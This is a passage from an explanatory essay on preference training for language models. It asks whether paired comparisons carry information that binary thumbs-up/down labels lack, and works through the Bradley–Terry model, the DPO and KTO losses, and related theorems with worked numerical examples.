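# Whether paired comparisons carry information that unpaired binary labels lack

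## What a comparison records and what a single label records

Developers of language models usually finish training with a stage that depends on judgements of the model's answers. The model responds to a set of prompts, annotators (people or other language models) judge the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kind of response the annotators liked more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although several of its current forms do not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

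The judgements come in two main formats. A *paired comparison* judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A *single label* judges one response on its own as good or bad, as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot do. Research on preference training has mostly relied on comparisons, but *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes single labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Anyone deciding which kind of judgement to pay annotators for therefore needs to know whether comparisons hold information that single labels cannot supply.

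### One prompt, annotated twice

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The short answer is one sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The long answer is a structured plan with steps for tonight, daily habits, a one-line rule for readers who want only that, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

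Suppose an annotator sees both answers and prefers the long one. The comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred, so the record would be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were poor. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in comparison data is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

Now suppose the annotator sees the two answers on separate days and gives each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two thumbs up would mean that both answers are acceptable, and two thumbs down that neither is, but neither result would show which answer is better. If the long answer gets a thumbs-up and the short one a thumbs-down, the labels are *discordant*, and they give an order as well as a verdict on each answer. In this example, each format can record something the other misses, since a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, and thumbs give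 a coarse verdict on each answer but only order the two when the labels differ.

Real interfaces often collect more than a binary label. Lambert describes five-point comparison scales, which run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and eight-point scales, which rule out ties. Developers frequently discard the extra detail by reducing it to a binary signal before training. Single responses can also receive a score from 1 to 5 instead of a thumbs up or down. The dispute concerns the binary versions of both formats.

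### A probability model for each format

A more exact account needs a *reward*, a number r(x,y) for how good response y is to prompt x. Nobody observes the reward directly, but annotators' judgements are evidence about it. A label model describes how those judgements depend on the reward.

For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a function of the difference in reward:

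P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large gap between them gives a probability close to one or zero.

The counterpart for a single label puts a threshold where the second response stood:

P(good | x, y) = σ(r(x,y) − τ(x))

The *approval threshold* τ(x) is the level at which the annotator is as likely to call a response good as bad. It may vary by prompt and by annotator, although the notation shows only the dependence on the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a closely related formula, representing the value a person perceives in a response as σ(β(r(x,y) − z₀(x))), where z₀(x) is a reference point that separates gains from losses and β sets how quickly the value saturates.

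Some invented numbers show how the two models differ. Suppose the short answer about sleep has reward 1, the long answer has reward 2, and the threshold is 0. The annotator then prefers the long answer with probability σ(1), about 0.73. The probability of a thumbs-up is 0.73 for the short answer and 0.88 for the long one. Now add 3 to both rewards. The comparison probability stays at 0.73 because the difference is still 1, but the thumbs-up probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.99. Lowering the threshold by 3 instead would raise the thumbs-up probabilities by the same amounts.

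A *prompt-level offset* is a quantity, like that 3, that depends only on the prompt and shifts the rewards or labels of all its responses equally. *Prompt difficulty* is the part of the offset that makes every response to a prompt more or less likely to be labeled "good". If models nearly always get a question wrong, for example, nearly all their responses to it will be labeled "bad". Offsets affect single labels but cancel out in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this cancellation as a proposition and concludes that a reward model (a network that predicts rewards) trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero level for each prompt. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better than the second.

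Both formulas are assumptions about annotators, and the Bradley–Terry model is easier to violate than it looks. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that, for any three responses, the reward differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must add up to zero. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.73, the model requires them to prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Cyclic preferences violate this requirement, but so would a probability of 0.73 for A over C, even though the ranking would be consistent. A larger network does not help, because no assignment of rewards can reproduce such preferences. The threshold formula can also be violated, for instance when one annotator is strict and another lenient. Much of the theoretical argument about the two formats assumes that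 both models hold.

### The policy that training aims at

A *policy*, written π(y|x), is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Preference training starts from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training distribution and responses from π. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The constant β, which is positive, sets the price of drift. Without the penalty, a policy could chase a high reward at the expense of, say, grammatical text.

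This problem has an exact solution, the *target policy*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert goes through the derivation line by line, and it is short enough to give here. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average, under π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β. By the definition of π*, that expression equals log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)] − log Z(x). The average of the first term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two coincide. The second term does not depend on π, so the minimum lies at π = π*.

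The target policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives the short sleep answer 80% and the long one 20%, then with β = 1 the target policy gives them about 60% and 40%. With β = 0.5, which halves the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, it gives them 35% and 65%.

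Now add to the reward any function h(x) of the prompt alone:

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + h(x))/β) = exp(h(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + h(x))/β) = exp(h(x)/β) · Z(x)

The factor exp(h(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the target policy is unchanged. Raising the rewards of both sleep answers by 3 leaves the split at 60 to 40. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and shows that equivalent rewards give the same comparison probabilities and target policy.

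It follows that only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect the target policy, and comparisons depend on those same differences. Most arguments in favour of comparisons start from this match. It does not settle the matter, because a single label also depends on the reward, and the differences may still be recoverable from labels despite the offset. The algebra does show that the level, which only single labels carry, is of no use for this particular objective. But the level may be exactly what a developer needs to decide whether a response is good enough to show to a user.

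### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The older form of RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to search for the target policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which the 2023 paper introduced, trains the policy directly on comparisons. Developers widely adopted it, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant.

The derivation begins by solving the formula for the target policy for the reward:

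r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is a nuisance. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards on one prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

This is the step at which Z(x) cancels. The probability of a comparison now depends only on the policy and the reference policy, both of which a computer can evaluate. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

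L = −E log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the one the annotator rejected. Training lowers this loss by widening the gap between the two terms, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Each of the two terms is an *implicit reward*, β times the log ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. At the target policy, the implicit reward equals r(x,y) − β log Z(x), so it differs from the true reward by an offset that depends only on the prompt. In the sleep example with β = 1, the true rewards of 1 and 2 become implicit rewards of about −0.30 and 0.70. The gap between them is still 1, and the DPO loss depends only on that gap.

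The DPO loss does not determine the final probability of either response. Wills and colleagues note that both responses can become less probable while the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the other. They describe DPO as ordinary logistic classification in which the input is a prompt and two responses, and the class is the annotator's choice. A method for single labels has one response per input, so it has no second log Z(x) to subtract. Whether that changes the resulting policy is one of the main points in dispute.

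### Three things that "pairing" can mean

People who say that pairing helps, or that it does not, may mean any of three things by "pairing". It can refer to *sampling*, where the developer draws two or more responses to each prompt, or to *annotation*, where the annotator compares responses. It can also refer to the *loss*. A pairwise loss such as DPO's depends on the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, while a pointwise loss depends on each response's implicit reward separately. The three often occur together, but they don't have to.

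| Practice | Responses per prompt | Question to the annotator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human comparisons | Two | Which is better? | Pairwise |
| KTO on thumbs from a chat product | One | Is this good? | Pointwise |
| DPO on pairs built from ratings | Several | What score does each deserve? | Pairwise |
| KTO on comparisons split in two | Two | Which is better? | Pointwise |

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains a policy on single labels by measuring each response's implicit reward against a reference point. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes another pointwise method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which uses the implicit reward as the logit, or log-odds, of a classifier that separates good responses from bad.

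Developers commonly build pairs from ratings. UltraFeedback, a dataset that many open models have used, contains scores for several responses to each prompt, and Lambert describes how its users pair the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one after a program has checked each separately. The loss is then pairwise even though no annotator compared the answers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports that several methods build pairs in this way even when numerical scores are available, and that the benefit is inconsistent. When such a method does help, the benefit cannot come from information that the scores lacked, because the pairs are derived from the scores.

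The reverse conversion, from comparisons to single labels, makes many experiments hard to interpret. To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split n comparisons into 2n single labels, marking every preferred response good and every rejected response bad. They call the assumption behind this marking naive. The conversion changes the loss but not how the responses were sampled or annotated. In some runs they kept only one response per prompt, so the training data contained no pairs. Even there, a "good" mark means that the response beat another response to the same prompt, now absent from the data. An annotator who had seen the response alone might have marked it differently, and two mediocre answers to a hard question would probably both have been marked bad. Such an experiment can show that a pairwise loss is unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence that the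 comparison was unnecessary, because every label came from one.

Which responses are sampled also limits how informative a comparison can be. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse habits of format or refusal from the data and little about subtle truthfulness.

One view is that comparisons supply something single labels do not, because comparing two responses to the same prompt removes any offset they share. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) argues that a pointwise loss, by contrast, makes the model adjust the level of each prompt's scores at the expense of ranking the responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues take the opposing view that a binary signal of good and bad, with a suitable loss, is enough to train a policy that matches or beats one trained on comparisons.

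## The case that comparisons carry information single labels lack

People who think comparisons carry extra information make three arguments. An annotator can compare two responses without keeping to a fixed standard. A comparison also orders two responses that would get the same label. Finally, in some statistical models, single labels provably add nothing to the data while comparisons add a great deal.

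### Judging without a scale

Annotators can choose the better of two responses without deciding how good a response must be to deserve a thumbs-up, or applying that standard consistently from day to day.

This argument comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago considered qualities such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen or a child's drawing, for which there is no ruler. He supposed that a person who looks at a specimen perceives some degree of excellence, and that this degree fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Faced with specimens A and B, the person calls A better whenever A's perceived degree is the higher at that moment. Nobody observes the perceived degrees, but the share of occasions on which A wins shows how far apart the two specimens typically lie:

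S_A − S_B = z · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the typical degrees of excellence, σ_A and σ_B measure how much each perception fluctuates, and ρ is the correlation between the fluctuations. The number z comes from a normal-curve table and depends only on how often A wins. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, and their standard deviation is the unit of measurement. The formula then becomes S_A − S_B = 1.414z. A specimen that wins 73% of its comparisons with another is therefore about 0.87 units above it.

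The scale is thus derived from the comparisons, so annotators don't need one to make their judgments. Its zero is arbitrary, and Thurstone assigned it to one of the specimens. He later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that perhaps the law's main characteristic was that it didn't depend on physical measurement. He had come to the problem as a teacher, when he found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious than which of two weights felt heavier. He wanted a theory good enough to restore proportions erased from the table of results. Such a theory makes it possible to check whether the comparisons are consistent with one another.

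In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model closely related to Thurstone's, with a logistic curve in place of his normal one. Bradley's interest grew out of sensory testing, another field that often lacks a natural measuring scale. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) collects the justifications statisticians have since found for the Bradley-Terry model and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure.

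Thurstone also saw that comparing two specimens cancels drift in the annotator's standard. A person in a generous mood perceives both as a little better than usual, so the mood drops out of the difference between them. The same subtraction removes prompt difficulty. Suppose two answers lie one unit apart, each perceived level has a standard deviation of 1, and mood accounts for half the variance. An annotator who sees the answers together ranks them correctly 84% of the time. If the annotator sees them on different days, in unrelated moods, the perceived levels are in the right order only 76% of the time. A thumbs-up also records much less than the perceived level.

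Comparisons have their own distortion, which Thurstone called contrast. An unusually good specimen can make the one beside it look worse, so the comparisons exaggerate the difference between them. Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found comparisons less noisy and typically faster to collect than numerical scores, but typically less informative.

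I think this argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns how hard the information is to get.

 A threshold that wanders at random adds noise to single labels, and enough labels can average the noise out.

### Order among responses with the same label

If the annotator is perfectly consistent, repeating the labels does not help. In the sleep example, both answers clear the threshold and get a thumbs-up every time, whereas a single comparison shows which one the annotator prefers. The target policy shifts probability towards the long answer, but a developer who knew only that both answers were good would have no reason to do so.

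How often two responses get the same label depends on where the threshold lies. If half the responses to a prompt are good, half of all random pairs get matching labels. If 90% are good, 82% of pairs do. A threshold that suited last year's model will therefore distinguish fewer pairs of responses from a better model, unless the developer raises it.

The standard reply is that real annotators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency is informative. Under the logistic threshold model, the two sleep answers have approval rates of 73% and 88%. The log-odds of those rates are 1 and 2, so their difference equals the difference in reward. With enough labels, we can recover both which answer is better and by how much. This works even if each annotator is consistent, provided their thresholds differ, because the better answer clears more people's thresholds. Variation in standards was a nuisance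 in Thurstone's argument, but here it is the source of the information.

Ranking two answers from unpaired labels can take many more judgments than comparing them directly. At these approval rates, a developer needs about 36 labels on each answer for the long one to receive more approvals 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a majority vote of 11 comparisons is as reliable. If both rewards rise by 3, the approval rates nearly coincide and the developer needs roughly 500 labels on each answer, while 11 comparisons still suffice. Developers rarely collect repeated labels on one response, so in practice a model would have to pool evidence from similar responses.

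The noise also has to depend on how good the answer is. If an annotator is certain that both answers are good but hits the wrong button one time in twenty, both answers have an approval rate of 95%, and no number of repeated labels will reveal which is better.

Comparisons also depend on noise, though for less information than single labels do. A perfectly consistent annotator's choice shows that the long answer is better, but not by how much. Rewards of 1 and 2 therefore produce the same record as rewards of 1 and 10. Yet with β = 1 and the same reference policy as before, the target policy gives the long answer about 40% of the time in the first case and over 99.9% in the second. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for agents that act over several steps. If people always prefer the stretch of behaviour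 with the higher total reward, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour.

Comparisons also require many judgments to estimate distances from frequencies. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that his law applies ideally when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. The frequencies can also mislead if some specimens produce more varied perceptions than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which observers pick the better specimen 71% of the time for two gaps, even though one gap is two-thirds the size of the other. So neither format easily yields exact reward differences, but consistent comparisons preserve the order of responses on the same side of the threshold, which consistent labels lose.

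### Models in which labels add nothing

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove theorems about this loss. Their task is to estimate an unknown number θ from n random samples. θ determines both the distribution of the samples and the reward of each one. Each sample is judged good if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative, without noise. In the standard case, the error from using the samples alone shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Adding the judgements can sometimes speed this up to 1/n, so halving the error takes only twice as much data.

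The simplest example uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean θ, where a sample's reward is proportional to the height of the curve at that point. The height is positive everywhere, so every sample is labeled good and the labels add no information. The error in estimating θ from n samples still shrinks like 1/√n.

Jourdan and Flammarion form comparisons by dividing the same n samples into n/2 separate pairs. The curve is higher at whichever sample is closer to θ, so each preference shows which side of the pair's midpoint θ is on. If the samples are 1.2 and 2.0 and the judge prefers 1.2, then θ is below 1.6. If the next pair is 0.6 and 1.8 and the judge prefers 1.8, then θ is above 1.2. Midpoints cluster around θ, and the distance from θ to the nearest midpoint on either side shrinks at the rate 1/n. For 10,000 samples, the bound in the proof implies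 that, with 95% probability, every value consistent with the comparisons is within 0.004 of θ. The 95% margin for the sample mean is about 0.02.

An obvious objection is that a judge who approves everything is a poor advertisement for single labels. Jourdan and Flammarion therefore construct a second example in which both labels occur. The samples lie between −1 and 1, θ lies between −3/2 and −1/2, and the density is

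p_θ(x) = ½ [1 + ¼ sign(x) + (1/20)(x² − ⅓ + θx)]

The reward is log p_θ(x) + log 2, so a sample is good when its density exceeds ½. The term with sign(x) adds ¼ to the bracket for positive samples and subtracts ¼ for negative ones. The last term is the only one that contains θ, and its absolute value never exceeds 13/120 (about 0.11), so every positive sample is good and every negative sample is bad, whatever θ is. At θ = −1 about 61% of the labels are good, but anyone who has seen the samples could fill in the labels without the judge. The error again shrinks like 1/√n.

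Now let the judge compare two positive samples, x and y, both of them good. The difference in density is

p_θ(x) − p_θ(y) = (1/40)(x − y)(x + y + θ)

so the preference reveals whether θ is above or below −(x + y). If the samples are 0.5 and 0.3, a preference for 0.5 means that θ is above −0.8. These cut points fall throughout the range of θ, and m pairs locate it with an error that shrinks like 1/m. In this example the practical difference is huge. At θ = −1, 10,000 samples with their labels give a standard error of about 0.34, in a range only 1 wide. Pairing the same samples gives 5,000 comparisons, which locate θ to within about 0.014 with 95% probability. All the gain comes from pairs of good samples, whose order the labels leave out.

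Another example favours labels. The samples follow an exponential distribution, with density θe^(−θx) for positive x, and the reward is the log of the density plus a known constant η, or log θ + η − θx. This reward falls as x rises, so a consistent judge always prefers the smaller sample, whatever θ is, and the comparisons add no information about θ. The labels change from good to bad at x = (η + log θ)/θ, which depends on θ. For most values of θ that allow any good samples, labels and samples together locate this point with an error that shrinks at the rate 1/n. Jourdan and Flammarion conclude that neither format is more informative in general.

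The results in both directions depend heavily on the judge's consistency. If the labels in the Gaussian example followed the logistic threshold model instead, a sample near θ would be labeled good about 73% of the time and a distant one about 50%, so the labels would help to locate θ. In the exponential example, Bradley–Terry noise would make the preference for the smaller sample stronger when θ was larger, so the comparisons would become informative. Jourdan and Flammarion show that labels return to the ordinary 1/√n rate under smooth noise of the logistic kind. The Bradley–Terry model is smooth in the same way, so for annotators who fit these models, the advantage of either format should be only a constant factor.

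If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that the true θ agrees with all of 1,000 labels is about 1 in 23,000, so a method that requires perfect agreement will almost certainly reject it. Jourdan and Flammarion suggest that methods that allow some violations may keep the 1/n rate, because random errors leave a sharp boundary between mostly good and mostly bad samples.

For a Gaussian with a log-likelihood reward and a known threshold that some samples pass and others fail, single labels also reach the 1/n rate. This holds even when the threshold is unknown, provided it is the same for all samples, because a developer can pair every good sample with every bad one and the threshold cancels. If human thresholds vary by prompt, the developer needs both a good and a bad sample for the same prompt to make such a pair.

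Language models are also far from the theorems' setting, in which one unknown number, θ, determines both the samples and their rewards. In preference training, the responses usually come from a model, and their probabilities need not reflect what annotators like. Uninformative labels therefore do more damage than in the theorems, where θ can still be estimated from the samples alone, because unlabelled responses give no information about an annotator's taste.

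In practice, the Gaussian example is closest to an easy prompt on which a lenient annotator approves every answer. The second example resembles a coding task in which annotators approve any program that runs and reject any that crashes. The developer could produce those labels by running the programs, but would still need another judgement to learn which working programs are better.

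## The case that single labels lose nothing essential

In DPO, the rejected response serves as a baseline, because the loss depends only on how far the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's. A method that got its baseline from another source would not need a second response and could learn from a single thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues built KTO on this idea. The case for single labels starts with KTO but also draws on the cost of labels and on information that comparisons leave out.

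### How KTO scores one response

The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

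KTO puts a response in place of the sum of money. The size of the outcome is the log ratio

u(x,y) = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

which is the implicit reward before multiplication by β. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The reference point is the average of u over the responses that the model would itself give to the prompt, and that average is the KL divergence from the reference policy:

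z₀(x) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

KTO then assigns the labeled response a value:

v(x,y) = λ_D σ(β(u(x,y) − z₀(x))) if the label is good

v(x,y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀(x) − u(x,y))) if the label is bad

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for a good response and λ_U for a bad one. Minimising it pushes good responses above the reference point and bad responses below it. The logistic function σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which is numerically unstable in training, but keeps the diminishing sensitivity in both directions.

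In the sleep example with β = 1, once the model has reached the target policy, the short and long answers have implicit rewards of −0.30 and 0.70, and the reference point is 0.11. A thumbs-up on the long answer then has a value of σ(0.60), about 0.64. A thumbs-up on the short answer has a value of 0.40, so there is more left to gain from raising its probability.

The weights λ_D, on good examples, and λ_U, on bad ones, represent loss aversion and also correct for an imbalance between the two kinds of example. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad, λ_D would be between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving more weight to the bad examples.

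Each label moves the probability of its response by an amount proportional to σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), where t = β(u − z₀). This factor peaks at 0.25 when the response is at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. If a response with a thumbs-up has an implicit reward 5 units below the reference point, the factor is 0.0066, about 38 times smaller than the peak. In DPO, the corresponding factor for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 5 units is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. KTO therefore learns little from examples whose labels strongly conflict with the model's implicit rewards. This helps when the label is wrong, but it hurts when the label is correct and the example is difficult, and Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO may underfit for this reason.

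### A reference point borrowed from other prompts

The reference point discourages crude ways of raising the value of good responses. Suppose annotators like one particular list, and the model makes every list more probable. Its average log ratio then rises along with that of the favoured list, so the value of the list hardly changes. To raise that value, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good response from its other responses.

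With the exact z₀, KTO also removes the offset that DPO removes by subtraction. At the target policy, the implicit reward βu equals r(x,y) − β log Z(x). The scaled reference point βz₀ is the average of the same expression over the policy's responses, so it equals the mean reward for the prompt minus β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

β(u(x,y) − z₀(x)) = r(x,y) − (mean reward for prompt x)

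The term log Z(x) drops out even though the data contain no second response. In theory, this is the best answer to the claim that only a pair can cancel it.

In practice nobody computes the exact z₀, because the model would have to generate fresh responses to every prompt throughout training. KTO uses a shortcut. It takes a *microbatch*, a small group of m examples that the computer processes together, and matches each prompt with the response that belongs to the next one:

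ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) Σᵢ log[π_θ(yᵢ₊₁|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ₊₁|xᵢ)])

KTO matches each prompt in a microbatch with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. If a question about sleep is followed by one about pasta, KTO computes a log ratio that measures how much training has changed the probability of the pasta recipe as an answer to the sleep question. It averages these log ratios, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for every example in the microbatch.

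Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use correctly matched responses for their estimate because annotators or developers have often picked them out as clear cases of good or bad, which gives them unusually large log ratios. They acknowledge that their estimate is biased. For example, it can be too low if the model learns to avoid a bad response whatever the prompt. They argue that people's reference points are biased too, since people judging a response think of others they have seen recently, whether or not those are relevant. When the reference policy has already learned from the good responses in the dataset, they expect the estimate to fall quickly to zero and suggest not computing it. The estimate seems to help, since fixing it at zero lowered scores by about four points on each of two reasoning benchmarks.

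However, the algebra above does not hold with the shared estimate. The mean reward and Z(x) are specific to each prompt, but ẑ₀, an average over mismatched pairs, is the same for the sleep question and the pasta question, so it cannot cancel an offset that differs between them. Even the exact z₀ is computed from the model's probabilities, so it carries no information about how strict the annotator was on a given prompt. KTO's loss can be computed without a second response, but it does not recover the information that a second response to the same prompt would have provided.

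### Many cheap labels against few comparisons

In *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization*, the conference version of the KTO paper, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe comparisons as relatively scarce and expensive to collect. When they designed KTO, they expected single labels to be the weaker signal and thought developers could compensate by using more of them. They were surprised that KTO could match DPO on the same data.

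The practical case for single labels is strong. A chatbot that shows one answer at a time can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down during ordinary use. For a comparison, it has to generate a second answer and get the user to read both. Single labels also don't have to be paired, so a developer can use all of a thousand complaints even if users sent only a hundred compliments. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that feedback this easy to collect helps developers to hear from groups that existing datasets neglect, and to train different models for different users.

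The number of labels needed depends on where the approval threshold lies. In the sleep example, ranking the two answers reliably took about 72 labels or 11 comparisons, so labels are cheaper if a comparison costs more than six or seven times as much as a label. That is plausible when the labels are clicks that users provide for free. When both answers were far above the threshold, the same task took about 1,000 labels, and a comparison would have to cost about 90 times as much as a label for labels to be cheaper. A developer therefore can't rely on volume alone and needs labels on responses that annotators might reasonably judge either way.

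Collecting more labels also doesn't correct a bias in who gives them. If users click mainly when an answer annoys them, more clicks give a more precise picture of annoyed users. Paying annotators to give single labels avoids this problem but removes much of the price advantage.

### When both responses are bad

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The model gives a wrong dose politely 45% of the time, the same wrong dose curtly 45% of the time, and the right dose 10% of the time. An annotator who sees the two wrong answers can only record which is better, and chooses the polite one 73% of the time.

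This preference constrains only the ratio of the two wrong answers' probabilities, not the probability of the right answer. If the policy is the simplest possible one, a table with one adjustable score per response, training it with DPO on this preference at β = 1 ends with the polite wrong answer at 67%, the curt one at 24% and the right answer at 9%. Although the comparison was accurate, training on it makes the model give one particular wrong dose more often.

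Two thumbs-down have the opposite effect. From the same starting point, the first KTO updates lower the probability of both wrong answers, which raises the probability of the right answer because probabilities add up to one. A comparison ranks a response only against its partner, while a single label records whether the response met the annotator's threshold for approval. As long as that threshold stays the same for every response to the prompt, a response labeled "bad" ranks below any response labeled "good", even if no annotator saw the two together.

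One remedy within the comparison format is to compare a wrong answer with the right one. Enough such comparisons would recover all the reward differences that the target policy needs, so the gap comes from which responses the developer sampled. But on a hard prompt, the model may produce a right answer so rarely that it never appears in a pair. The developer could also add a "both are bad" button, although the annotator would then be giving two single labels along with the comparison.

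Two thumbs-down labels also don't specify where the lost probability should go. The right answer gained probability in this example because it was the only alternative. A language model has countless alternatives, including gibberish, and Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that a model already trained on good responses tends to scatter the probability it takes away from bad ones. Negative labels therefore work best on a model that already has reasonable alternatives.

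The argument does not apply to single labels made by splitting comparisons. In that case, the polite answer with the wrong dose is labeled "good", and KTO will raise its probability much as DPO would.

### Theorem 4.2: equal preferences, different values

Ethayarajh and colleagues make the point about level more formally. If two rewards differ only by a function of the prompt, h(x), they give the same comparison probabilities and the same target policy. Under Theorem 4.2, the value people perceive in the responses may still differ between the two rewards. A method could therefore fit every comparison perfectly even though the data didn't determine how satisfied people were.

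The sleep example shows that the theorem depends on how the reference point is set. Adding 3 to both rewards made each answer more likely to get a thumbs-up, and with β = 1 and the reference point fixed at 0, the perceived values rise by the same amounts as those probabilities. Suppose instead that people measure an answer against the mean reward for that prompt, which is 1.40 under the target policy. The perceived values are then 0.40 for the short answer and 0.64 for the long one. Adding 3 to the rewards also adds 3 to the mean, so the values don't change. The same holds for adding any h(x).

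So the theorem assumes that people's standard for a prompt stays the same when all the answers to it get better. This may well be true of someone using a new product, but it seems less likely of someone who has learned to expect good answers to easy questions. KTO's reference point, in its exact form, also moves when the answers improve, because KTO subtracts the mean reward for the prompt.

The paper's revisions made this assumption explicit. Ethayarajh and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024 and had revised it three times by November. In the conference version, the reference point could be an average over many prompts and their responses. The proof chose an h(x) that averages to zero, such as +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, so the reference point stayed the same while the perceived values on each prompt changed. The current version averages over responses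 to a single prompt. That choice of h(x) no longer works, because the average of h(x) for one prompt is h(x) itself. The new proof instead adds the same constant to every reward, and the theorem now includes the condition that the reference point is "held fixed" when the reward shifts. The revision also removes an earlier misstatement that the reward, rather than the policy, maximises the training objective.

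Even if the condition holds, h(x) has no bearing on the standard training objective. It would matter to a developer who wanted, for example, to maximise average perceived value. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of KL divergence and the reference policy gives the long answer 20% of the time. With the reference point fixed at 0 and rewards of 1 and 2, the best policy gives the long answer about 53% of the time. With rewards of 4 and 5, it does so only 22% of the time, because people are almost fully satisfied with either answer and the small improvement doesn't justify a larger departure from the reference policy. Approval rates, unlike comparisons, can distinguish these two situations. Theorem 4.2 is thus a reason to collect single labels if satisfaction levels off and the developer's objective takes that into account, which the standard objective does not.

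### Theorem 4.3: contradictory preferences

The other theorem concerns annotators who disagree. Some share p of them, more than half, prefer response a to response b, and the rest prefer b. Writing Δ for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the average DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

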